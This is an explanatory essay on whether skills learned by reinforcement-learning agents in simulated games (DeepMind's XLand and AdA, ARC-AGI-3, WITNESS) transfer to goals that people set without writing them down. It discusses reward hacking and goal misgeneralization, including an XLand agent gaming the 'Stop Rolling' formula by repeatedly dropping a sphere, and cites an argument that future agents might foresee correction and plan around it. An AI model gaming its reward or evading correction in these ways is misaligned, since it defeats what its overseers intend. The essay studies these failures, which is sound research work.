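# From Simulated Games to Human-Set Goals: Does Learned Competence Carry Over?

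## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, that rates how well it did. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earned more reward. The best-known successes are in games such as Go, chess, poker and StarCraft II, partly because the reward is easy to supply when software already keeps the score. Outside games, somebody has to decide what counts as success, and people often do this by looking at the result, without having said beforehand what they wanted.

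In July 2021, DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* announced XLand, a family of simulated worlds in which the company had trained a single agent on a very large number of different games. A reader commenting on the news online that year suggested that the real world is one more game, in which humans decide the reward subjectively and without an explicit rule. The agent would bring some general competence from earlier games but would have to learn new rules that nobody has stated. The commenter thought XLand might extend naturally to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine has to work out what a person wants while helping that person.

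The idea is appealing mostly because a simulator can score millions of attempts at little expense, while every human judgement takes somebody's time. It would therefore be convenient if agents could do most of their learning in simulation. But the comment is only a few sentences long, and it gives no argument that competence (the ability to bring about whatever outcome the agent aims at) carries over to goals set by humans.

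Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of the field, have since drawn the same contrast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They write that reinforcement learning mastered many simulated problems with a single, exactly defined reward, but did not progress to open-ended problems with many seemingly ill-defined rewards. They expect it to do so soon, once agents learn from long streams of real experience.

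### States, actions and rewards

An agent drives a courier van in a simulated town. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the van is, which parcels are on board, and which streets are closed. An action is a move the agent can make, such as turning left or handing over a parcel. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually written π. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state.

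Training looks for a policy with a high expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t r_t ], with the sum running over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a parcel that reaches its customer ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the sum instead of 1. E is the average over all randomness, both in the town and in the policy's own choices. J therefore gives each policy a single number, and we can rank two policies by comparing these numbers.

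A reward is written if it comes from an explicit rule in a program, such as +1 for every parcel. It is human-set if it depends on what people want or judge and no complete rule for it is written down. The formula treats both kinds alike, which is probably why the step from games to the world can look small.

### What a game supplies and the world does not

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) attributes the slow uptake of reinforcement learning outside simulation mainly to a gap between tidy experimental set-ups and poorly defined real systems. The obvious example is the score, which a game returns after every action, even if it stays at zero until the last move, as in chess. Real tasks seldom come with one. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists nine obstacles to practical use, including reward functions that are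 unspecified or that mix several objectives. For example, a controller may have to reach its target quickly and also save energy, so somebody has to decide how many seconds a unit of energy is worth.

A game also restarts automatically. If the simulated courier drives into the river, the program puts the van back at the depot and starts the next attempt, whereas in the real world a person has to fetch it. According to *Leave no Trace* (2017), such manual resets are the bottleneck for many real tasks, because data collection stops while the agent waits for someone to reset the scene, and a bad policy can reach a state from which there is no recovery. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compared training with and without resets and found that learning without them was harder, and much harder when the agent worked from images instead of a short list of measurements.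 Even agents that earned a high reward while training on such measurements without resets did very poorly when tested afterwards.

A game's rules also stay fixed, whereas real systems change over time. Good simulators of real systems are rare, and some safety limits must hold even while the agent is still learning. Games also end. The simulated day is over and the score is final when the last parcel has left the van, but a real courier firm may hear about a flattened flowerbed a week later. Some of the goals Silver and Sutton have in mind, such as improving a person's health or learning a language, run for months or years with no agreed finish.

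Part of the question is about the difference between simulation and the real world, whatever goal people set. An agent could have a perfect reward and still fail because the real streets differ from the simulated ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that a task with an explicit reward function may still be too dangerous, costly or slow to practise freely in the real environment. The agent then practises in an inaccurate simulation, and roboticists call this difference the reality gap.

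### Skill, reward and goal

The commenter's idea works only if the courier still drives well in a new town, the reward ranks its behaviour as the people there would, and the agent has learned the goal its trainers intended. Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. A toy example with invented numbers illustrates each condition separately.

Suppose the written reward is +1 per parcel, with no discounting. Route A delivers 10 parcels. Route B delivers 12 but tramples three gardens on the way. B scores higher, so training pushes the policy towards it. The residents count each trampled garden as −2, which makes B worth 12 − 6 = 6 to them and A worth 10. This is reward misspecification, in which the reward ranks some behaviour differently from the people whose wishes it stands for. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls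 a reward misspecified to the extent that it departs from its designer's actual preferences, and uses "reward hacking" for cases where a policy gains a high reward by exploiting the departure. The courier needs no cunning to do this, because the written reward counts parcels and ignores gardens.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures how wrong a reward is by the gap between the stated reward and the true one at each step. Each trampled garden adds a gap of 2, so route B has a total gap of 6. The size of the gap can mislead, though, because the harm comes from ranking the routes in the wrong order. If the residents valued each parcel at half a point and didn't mind about the gardens, the gap would be 5 on route A and 6 on route B, but the score would still rank the routes correctly.

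*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. Its main result is that if the agent may use any policy, including policies that act partly at random, two rewards are hackable unless they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The courier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the residents mind the gardens much less, at −0.5 each. Route B is now worth 10.5 to them and route A is worth 10, so B ranks first both for the residents and by score. Now consider a policy that takes route B on nine days out of ten and stays in the depot on the tenth. Its average score is 10.8, which is above route A's 10, but its average worth to the residents is 9.45, which is below it. The two rankings therefore disagree about whether this policy is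 better than always taking route A, although they order the individual routes the same way.

It is less clear how much this should worry anyone, because the theorem shows that a bad pair of policies exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and they prove that any finite set of policies allows at least one non-trivial pair of rewards that is safe in their sense. But a good average match between the score and people's wishes is weak reassurance, since in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), agents often pursued a flawed reward at the cost of the true one even where the two were positively correlated. Only one of the four environments in that comparison showed a negative correlation.

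Now suppose we correct the reward to subtract 2 points for each garden, and move the trained courier to a new town. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use, and the step from a game to the world always involves one. (Reward misspecification doesn't require a shift, since route B was already a bad route in the training town.) If the new town has snow, the courier, which has never driven on snow, might deliver three parcels, then slide into a ditch and stay there, earning 3 points. The reward is right, and the goal may be right too, but the skill has failed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this a failure of capability generalization.

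A failure of goal can happen without the snow. Suppose every customer in the training town happened to have a red door. The reward was +1 for each parcel delivered to its proper address, which is exactly what people wanted, but leaving parcels at red doors earned just as much, so nothing in training distinguished the two goals. In the new town, customers' doors come in all colours. The courier drives well, avoids the gardens, and leaves ten parcels at ten red doors, but only two are the right ones, so it earns 2. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though the training reward was correct.

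The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires an agent's behaviour to be consistent with some goal other than the intended one, but it does not require the agent to represent that goal internally or desire to pursue it. It also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose. If the courier can read an address label and goes to the red door anyway, both definitions apply. If it never learned to read labels because it never had to in the training town, only Langosco and colleagues' definition applies, and the problem is arguably a missing skill. An observer who sees only parcels at the wrong doors cannot tell which case it is.

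The difference matters because the failures need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that estimates the reward. Better prediction would help the courier in the snow, but it could make the red-door courier worse by getting it to the wrong doors more efficiently. Langosco and colleagues suggest that failures of goal might be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent causes accidents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that goal misspecification and misgeneralization can also occur together. For example, a courier trained on the parcels-only score could trample gardens on its way to the red doors.

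### How people can set the reward

People who set the reward have to convey it somehow. The most direct way is to write it as a rule in a program, such as −2 per garden. The rule is as exact as a game score, but it covers only what its author thought of. The corrected rule for the courier still leaves out noise, dogs and parked cars.

People can also describe what they want in words and have a machine turn the description into a reward. Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that takes the user's goal and signals from the environment as input and outputs the reward as a number. If the goal is to improve the user's fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken, and adjust the combination over time based on how satisfied the user reports being. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a published reply, objects that the agent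 would be maximizing a measurement. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, for example, strapping it to a paint shaker would raise the count without making the user fitter. The user could complain, and the reward would change. The reply grants that catching and fixing such faults works well for today's agents, but argues that it will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it.

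People can instead watch what the agent does and judge it. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements so that they don't have to watch everything. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* notes that human feedback may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. When people judge and what they can see also matter. Silver and Sutton distinguish an expert who rates a proposed cake recipe from a person who has eaten the cake, since only the eater's report measures a consequence. A resident who saw only the courier's list of delivered parcels would rate route B above route A.

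Finally, the agent could infer the reward from what people do, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework the commenter mentioned. Researchers also call this an assistance game, a two-player model in which human and machine share a reward that only the human knows. A courier might see residents walking round the flowerbeds and infer that flowerbeds matter. The inference can be wrong, since people also walk round things they don't value, such as puddles. Based on their theorem, Skalse and colleagues suggest that researchers should perhaps treat rewards learned from judgements or behaviour as aids to learning a policy, not as specifications to optimize. They add that the strictness of their definition weakens this conclusion.

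## XLand: one agent trained on hundreds of thousands of games

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent that prompted the commenter's idea. A program set every goal, scored every moment of play and showed the agent its own goal in full, so the agent never had to work out what anyone wanted. We can therefore learn a good deal from the experiment about whether skill carries over to new games, but very little about whether an agent could serve a goal that nobody has written down.

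XLand is a 3D space with simulated physics. The agent sees it in the first person as a small, low-resolution image. Each task combines a world, a game and co-players. The world fixes the layout of floors and ramps and the starting positions of the objects. The game gives each player a goal. The co-players are other programs, which may help, compete or stand still. Players can pick things up, and each carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or a player for three seconds.

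### From a formula to a score

Goals are built from predicates, which are statements that are true or false of the world at a given moment. XLand has four relations (near, on, see and hold), which apply to nine objects, five floor colours and the players. Together they yield 212 predicates, and the program has a test for each. For example, two objects count as near each other if they are at most a metre apart.

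A goal joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". It can also require that a predicate be false. One possible goal is "hold the purple sphere and be near the yellow cube, or see the opponent and have the black pyramid on the orange floor". To score a moment of play, the program gives each predicate a 1 if it is true and a 0 if it is false, takes the lowest value within each option, and then takes the highest value across the options:

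r = max( min(hold, near), min(see, on) )

Suppose the agent is holding the purple sphere, but the yellow cube is on the far side of the room. The first option is then min(1, 0) = 0. If the opponent is in view and the pyramid is on the orange floor, the second option is min(1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. When the opponent walks out of sight, the reward drops to 0. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes in real time, and the program gives the reward at every step. Without discounting, the agent's score is the number of steps, out of 900, during which its goal was true.

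The agent receives this formula as a table of numbers, in which each row is an option and each entry marks a predicate as required, forbidden or irrelevant, although DeepMind's announcement called it a text description. The agent does not see the other players' goals, and its policy does not see the reward either. The reward changes the network during training, but while playing, the agent has to tell from the picture whether it has succeeded. Stooke and colleagues could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was in a rewarding state, with at least 80% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on rewarding and on unrewarding moments).

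The courier from the toy example would find its job much easier if every new town gave it such a table. XLand's program also helped during training, when the network had to predict whether each predicate in its goal was currently true and the simulator supplied the right answers. A trainer can do this for "the sphere is near the cube" because the simulator tracks every object's position, but there is no comparable source of right answers for "the customer is pleased".

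### The training loop

The core of the loop is ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Most randomly generated tasks are useless to an agent early in training, because it either never gets a reward and has nothing to learn from, or succeeds whatever it does and learns little.

Stooke and colleagues therefore filter the training tasks. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each try a candidate task ten times. The task enters training only if the agent doesn't already score highly on it and reliably beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. In one example setting, the agent has to beat the random policy by at least 2 points in all ten attempts. In another, the filter rejects any task on which the agent scores more than 450 even once. As the agent improves, tasks that used to pass become too easy and harder ones replace them.

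The filter's thresholds for "too easy" and "too hard" may need to change during training, so they evolve as well. A population of agents trains side by side, each with its own thresholds, and the program periodically compares them on a separate set of tasks. It then replaces a worse agent with a copy of a better one, including its network and thresholds, and randomly alters some of the copy's settings.

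Agents are hard to compare by raw score, because one game may allow 800 points and another only 20. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each score by an estimate of the best achievable score on that game, taken from the strongest mixture of agents trained so far. They then compare agents at several percentiles instead of by average. An agent's 10th percentile is the normalized score it reaches or exceeds on about nine-tenths of the games. A specialist that excels at half the games and scores nothing on the rest could have a good average, but its 10th percentile would be zero.

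The outermost part of the loop replaces the whole population. New agents start with fresh networks and spend their first four billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation, then learn from reward alone. In the first two of the five generations, agents earned reward alternately for making their goal true and for making it false again. This got them to interfere with their surroundings. Under the normal reward they were reluctant to do so, because they could not see the reward and any change might lose it.

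Much of the agents' performance depended on these additions. In a test of the later stages, Stooke and colleagues trained agents with parts of the method missing. The best agent's 10th-percentile performance fell by about 20% without the selection among agents, and by roughly another 30% when the agents also had a simpler network. Removing only the task filter lowered it by about 65%. In the early stages, an agent without the filter or the odd reward learned nothing meaningful.

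According to DeepMind, each agent of the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, taking 200 billion steps in total. At 900 steps per two-minute game, that is about 220 million rounds, or about 850 years of continuous play. People probably couldn't have scored even a small part of this by hand, so in practice this kind of training needed a written reward.

### What carried over

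The main test used 1,678 combinations of world and game that the agents had not seen in training, each with seven different co-players. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of these tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that the remaining 5% were impossible, mostly because they required the agent to make another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. The agent's normalized score was 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median.

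These are strong results for zero-shot play, meaning play without further training on the new task, but it is easy to read too much into them. An agent "participates" in a task if it earns reward on even one of 900 steps. The median of 112% is relative to other trained agents, so it does not show that the agent plays nearly as well as possible, or as well as a person.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and held these out of training too. The final agent scored an average of 585 out of 900 on them. Some of its solutions look inventive. In one task, it had to get close to a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, which could not happen in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed partly on the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. In another, it had to place a purple cube close to both a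 black cube and a yellow one while keeping those two apart. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute, found the right arrangement and stopped. It's debatable how much planning either solution involved, and DeepMind admits that such behaviour often appears accidental, but the agent did detect when it had succeeded.

A task called Stop Rolling shows that even a goal this simple can differ from what its author had in mind. A sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward whenever the sphere is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The best fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, collecting reward during each fall. Each fall satisfied the formula, though hardly anyone would say the agent had stopped the sphere from rolling. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body, which is closer to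 what the task's name describes.

In one task that the agent fails, it has to get near an object on the other side of a chasm, which it can only do by building a ramp. It falls into the chasm and stays there. The training worlds contained no inescapable places, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that their agents assume they cannot get trapped. An explanation that doesn't attribute assumptions to the agents is that falling never reduced their reward much in training, so they had no reason to learn to avoid it. Either way, the agent is given the right goal but lacks a skill that its training never required.

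Adding a chasm to the training worlds would probably have fixed this particular fault. But a designer would first have to think of it, and the real world has many more ways to get permanently stuck than a designer is likely to list.

The agent also failed when it had to build several ramps in a row, and when it had to lead a co-player to a particular floor. In the second task, the co-player followed the agent, so walking to the floor would have been enough. The agent didn't discover this because it didn't experiment with the co-player's behaviour.

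Stooke and colleagues then trained the agent for another 100 million steps on each of several hand-written tasks, which took about 30 minutes per task. This fixed the last failure, and the agent consistently led the co-player to the right floor. The average score across the tasks rose from 39% of the maximum to 77%. An agent trained from scratch reached only about 9% in the same time, so the general training clearly gave a head start. However, 30 minutes on DeepMind's hardware is about 111,000 games, or five months of continuous play. The program scored all of these games, and a person would take considerably longer to judge them.

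### The argument over what it meant

Readers online disagreed from the start about how significant the work was. One compared the agent to the first GPT, the 2018 language model that led to GPT-3 two years later, and expected a few more papers and much more computing power to produce a similar jump for agents that pursue goals. This reader considered the agent already general, but very bad at most things.

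Another reader took the result as support for *Reward is Enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. *Reward is Enough* argues that maximizing reward in a rich enough environment could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, without a separate method for each. XLand fits this up to a point, since the agent learned to build a ramp without being taught, from a reward that is always either 0 or 1.

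But Stooke and colleagues also report that pure reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks did not succeed. Training needed the filter, the imitation of earlier agents and the help with predicates. A defender of the thesis can reply that these are merely ways to maximize reward faster, which seems fair. The more serious limitation for human-set goals is that the thesis assumes a reward already exists. Even if reward is enough to make an agent capable, somebody still has to design a reward that reflects what people want.

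Sceptics pointed out that objects fell, rolled and blocked the way identically in every world, so the agent had 200 billion steps to get used to the physics, and only the layout and the goal were new. One reply was that humans also evolved under a single set of physical laws and didn't need to generalize to others. The sceptics answered that people still have to learn a lot about how their world works. A Bronze Age smith, for example, was not born knowing how metals behave.

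I think the sceptic has the better of this exchange, at least as far as the courier is concerned.

 A new town differs from the old one in more than its street plan, since the brakes may be worn and the parcels heavier.

Another objection was that the goals were written in simple logic. That logic can express any combination of the 212 predicates using "and", "or" and "not", but two other features limit the goals more. The reward depends only on the present state of the world, so a goal such as "put the cube back where you found it" has no direct translation. And although Stooke and colleagues write that they could easily add more relations, each one needs a test that a program can run on the simulator's state. Such a test is easy to write for "on the orange floor" but would be harder to write for "tidy" or "polite".

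A reader who had worked on smaller agents of this kind concluded that people would struggle to express human values in such a syntax. They also expected realistic simulators to be extremely expensive, and thought that an agent trained from scratch needs far too much data. Stating goals in ordinary language, to a network that had already learned from text, would have eased the first worry. Someone else suggested adding assistants to XLand that would have to infer another player's goal from its behaviour.

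### AdA: learning within a few trials

DeepMind's next agent partly addressed the objection about physics. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the company's Adaptive Agents Team, introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA, and an extended XLand in which the rules of the world vary from task to task. A production rule consists of a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. XLand can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out which objects combine and which combinations lead to a dead end. Gravity and movement stay the same, but the agent can no longer always know in advance what its actions will do.

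AdA gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. After each trial the world resets, but the agent keeps its memory. During training, an episode consisted of one to six trials, and the agent learned from the reward across them. This makes exploration worthwhile, because the agent can use a rule it discovers in the first trial to earn reward in all the later ones. Researchers call the method meta-reinforcement learning, since the agent is learning how to learn. During testing, AdA's network no longer changes, so any improvement between trials on a new task comes from what the agent remembers.

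The team reports that AdA adapts to unfamiliar tasks within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. This ability depends heavily on the kind of memory the network has. A standard recurrent network, which compresses the past into a running summary, could not adapt in these tasks, but networks that can look back at particular earlier moments could.

Unlike its predecessor, AdA receives the previous step's reward as an input. Suppose it brings two objects together, a new one appears, and the reward turns to 1. In the next trial it can go straight to that combination, then look for a quicker way to do it. If nobody supplied the reward, its memory would show zero reward even for the attempts that worked. AdA also sees the goal, so it might still recognize success from the picture, as the 2021 agent did. But its training gave it an accurate reward at every step, so there is little reason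 to expect it to do as well without one.

This makes the commenter's idea far more practical, because a person could watch a handful of 40-second trials and press a button whenever things went well, instead of judging 111,000 games. The agent also does better after a first-person demonstration, so a person could show it what to do. But a person pressing a button reacts late, changes their mind and cares about things that no formula includes, whereas AdA practised only with a reward that was always correct and always matched the goal it was shown. It also practised in a world that reset itself, so even an irreversible mistake affected only the rest of that trial.

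Both agents are now part of the subject's history, and work from 2025 has mostly changed how agents receive goals and rewards. DeepMind's SIMA 2 takes goals in ordinary words and uses a model to judge whether it succeeded. Silver and Sutton, who co-wrote *Reward is Enough* with two others, likewise proposed in 2025 that a network should compute the reward from what the user asks for. Goals then no longer have to be built from 212 predicates, but the agent can be scored incorrectly on whether it did what the goal asked, which in XLand could only happen through a bug.

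## WITNESS and ARC-AGI-3: games whose rules are not stated

XLand and AdA always showed the agent its goal. Two collections of games from 2026 tell the player less. ARC-AGI-3 gives no instructions, so the player has to discover both what its moves do and what counts as winning. WITNESS shows the player where to go but not the rules for getting there. The players are mostly large language models, which are networks trained first on text.

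These games are closer to the commenter's picture of the real world as a game with unstated rules. But their reward is still written, because a program the player can't read contains the complete rule and checks every attempt against it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 hides its rules and keeps score

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players can rely only on basic notions, such as objects persisting and colliding. The prompt says little more than that the model is playing a game and should try to win.

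The player learns from how the grid changes after each move. Every game has several levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basic idea. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an attempt at a level ends when the player completes it or gets a "game over". The player can also restart the level, which counts as an action.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public tried each game, and for each level the foundation took a middling performer among those who finished as its baseline. The score for a completed level is

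(human actions ÷ player's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. If the person needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count. Later levels also weigh more. In a game with five levels, a player that completes only the first, at human pace, scores 1/15, or 6.7%.

The foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten testers finished it, so the figure doesn't show that a typical person would solve every game.

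### From 0.5% to 99.9% within six months

At the March release, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50%, less than a tenth of what our player would get for finishing only the first level. Scores rose slowly at first and then very fast. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

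The two figures come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

Memory seems to matter more here than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using OpenAI's context management, well above its best result on the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap in July, when its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% after OpenAI switched on the same two features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers such settings fair if they are available to all users and were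 not developed for the benchmark.

So the 99.9% is a legitimate result, but it shouldn't be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. With its memory intact and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

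*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a newer result, a score of 16.53 on hidden competition games. The system had to run offline on one graphics processor within nine hours, so its score is weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

It is less clear what the models got better at. Part of the early difficulty may have been reading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games as short strings of text, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level. But the public games are easier than the official ones, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reading the grid was not the obstacle. Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a hand-built harness and 97.1% with one, so it could evidently read the grid once it had a suitable strategy. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

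Familiarity with the genre is another possibility. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it did. The article also describes early tests by Guanghan Ning, the lead author of WITNESS. In a puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it had recognized them rather than discovering them through play. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

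### One WITNESS level, path by path

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its puzzles on the video game *The Witness*, in which the player draws a line across a panel. The model is given the board as a text drawing with a legend. It is told how to submit a path and how to restart, but not which button moves in which direction or which paths the level allows.

In an invented example level, four squares form a two-by-two block, with black squares on the left and white squares on the right. The path runs along the edges of the squares from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. The hidden rule is that the path must separate the colours. In this example, the model has already learned what its buttons do.

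The model first goes up the left side and across the top, then submits. The program rejects the path, highlights the squares that break the rule, and puts the model back at the start. At least two rules could explain the rejection. The path might have to touch every square, and this one missed the bottom-right square. Or it might have to separate black squares from white ones, and this one left all four on the same side.

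A good second path would distinguish between the hypotheses. The model goes up one edge, straight across the middle, and up again. This path touches all four squares but leaves one black and one white square on each side. The program rejects it, which rules out the first hypothesis. The model then goes right, up through the middle, and right again. This path separates the colours, and the program accepts it.

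Each attempt took four moves and one submission, so the level took 15 actions. WITNESS scores efficiency almost exactly as ARC-AGI-3 does, but its human baseline is the average for team members who hadn't seen the rule. If they averaged 10 actions, the model gets (10/15)², or 44%.

The model could have scored 100% without trying the second path, because the third one satisfies both hypotheses. But that would not have shown which hypothesis was true, and the wrong one could fail on a larger board. The paths it tried still don't exclude a rule such as "the first move must be to the right". The designers prepare a list of wrong rules and choose levels so that each rule fails on at least one of them. A player therefore often has to revise its hypothesis as it advances.

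An automated pipeline turns short descriptions of rules into new games. It discarded 97% of the candidate levels, mostly because random play could solve them or too many paths led to a solution. The private test has 17 of these games, with 20 levels each.

Ning and colleagues ran 18 models on each test game five times. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, solved 24% of the levels, an average of almost five out of 20 per run. A run ends at the first level the model fails to solve within its budget, and all later levels count as unsolved, so 24% is not the model's chance of solving any given level. GPT-6 Astra, which had just beaten the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, solved 23% of the levels, but it solved all 20 in 10 of its 85 runs, compared with two for Fable 5.

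### What changes when the rules are stated

A low score could mean that a model fails to find the rules or that it can't follow them. To separate the two, Ning and colleagues put the true rules of eight validation games in the prompt. As a control, they gave the models general advice of the same length. The table shows the efficiency scores on the first five levels, where 100 means roughly human pace throughout.

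| Model | No help | General advice | Rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after 10 rounds of training | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

Once Opus 5 had the rules, it solved every level in all 40 runs, so its difficulty was almost entirely in discovering them. The same applies to Astra. These games are slightly more familiar than the private ones, since four of the eight combine rules from the video game that models may have read about. That probably makes the rules easier to guess, so the results, if anything, understate how much having to discover the rules hurts a model's performance on a new game.

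This result is mixed for human-set goals. The strongest models can follow a complete rule very well, at least on small boards, but people often can't supply one.

The untrained smaller model barely improved when given the rules, so at least part of its problem was planning a path that obeys them.

### Training on hidden rules

Ning and colleagues then trained this smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The 22 training games shared no rules with the private test. The model earned 1 point for each level it solved and another 0.5 points for finishing all ten levels of a game, and it lost 0.005 points for each response the harness requested. In each of 30 rounds, it attempted every game eight times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for that game. It got no reward for stating a correct rule.

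On the private test, the efficiency score rose from 2.1 to 5.4, and the number of solved levels rose from 67 to 122 out of 1,700. A version of the experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model produced no improvement. Ning and colleagues suggest that this model never received a useful learning signal. If so, Stooke and colleagues had the same problem in XLand when tasks were too hard for a beginner.

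Training improved the larger model's score slightly. Ning and colleagues switched off the model's extended reasoning for this experiment. With extended reasoning on, the untrained model had scored 6.4 on the same games, so it helped at least as much as training did.

The last row of the table shows that after ten rounds of training, the model's score had risen by about 8 points without help and by almost 38 with the rules stated. The model seems to have become much better at using rules it is given but only somewhat better at finding them. Its score with the rules might have been higher still if it hadn't run out of space before writing down a plan in 57% of its responses.

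The abstract of *WITNESS* goes further and claims transfer to "real-world tasks". The evidence is an average gain of 4.1 percentage points on four outside benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 6.2. They measure the following:

- CipherBank asks the model to decipher texts, and Ning and colleagues used the ciphers its makers had invented. The gain was 4.8 points.
- PhysGym asks it to work out the law behind a simulated physical system by running experiments. The gain was 3.4 points, and the interval reaches down to zero.
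- WILT hides a logical rule and measures how many candidate rules the model's first five experiments eliminate. The gain was 2.3 points.
- Failing-to-Falsify uses a classic psychology puzzle in which the player guesses the rule behind number triples such as 2, 4, 6. It measures how often the model picks tests that conflict with its own guess. The gain was 6.1 points, but the interval includes zero.

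None of these is a real-world task in the ordinary sense. Each has a fixed answer or scoring formula that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. PhysGym comes closest, but its physical systems are simulated too. The gains support the narrower claim that practice at finding rules in grid puzzles helps a little with finding rules elsewhere. That is still more than XLand showed, since its agents were tested only within XLand. According to the paper's appendix, the effect is modest and the evidence uneven.

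Ning and five of his eight co-authors work at Fleet AI, a company that has also moved WITNESS onto its in-house platform. This is a reason to want an independent replication, particularly of the claim about the real world, though it doesn't mean the numbers are wrong.

### A hidden rule and a human norm

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games test how an agent handles novelty and ambiguity, plans, and adapts, and that real-world tasks make the same demands. This is partly right, since a courier in a new town also has to explore, form hypotheses and drop the ones that fail. But in its September analysis of Astra, ARC Prize acknowledges that the mechanics and goals of its games are deterministic and closed-ended, which matters a great deal when an agent has to work out what people want.

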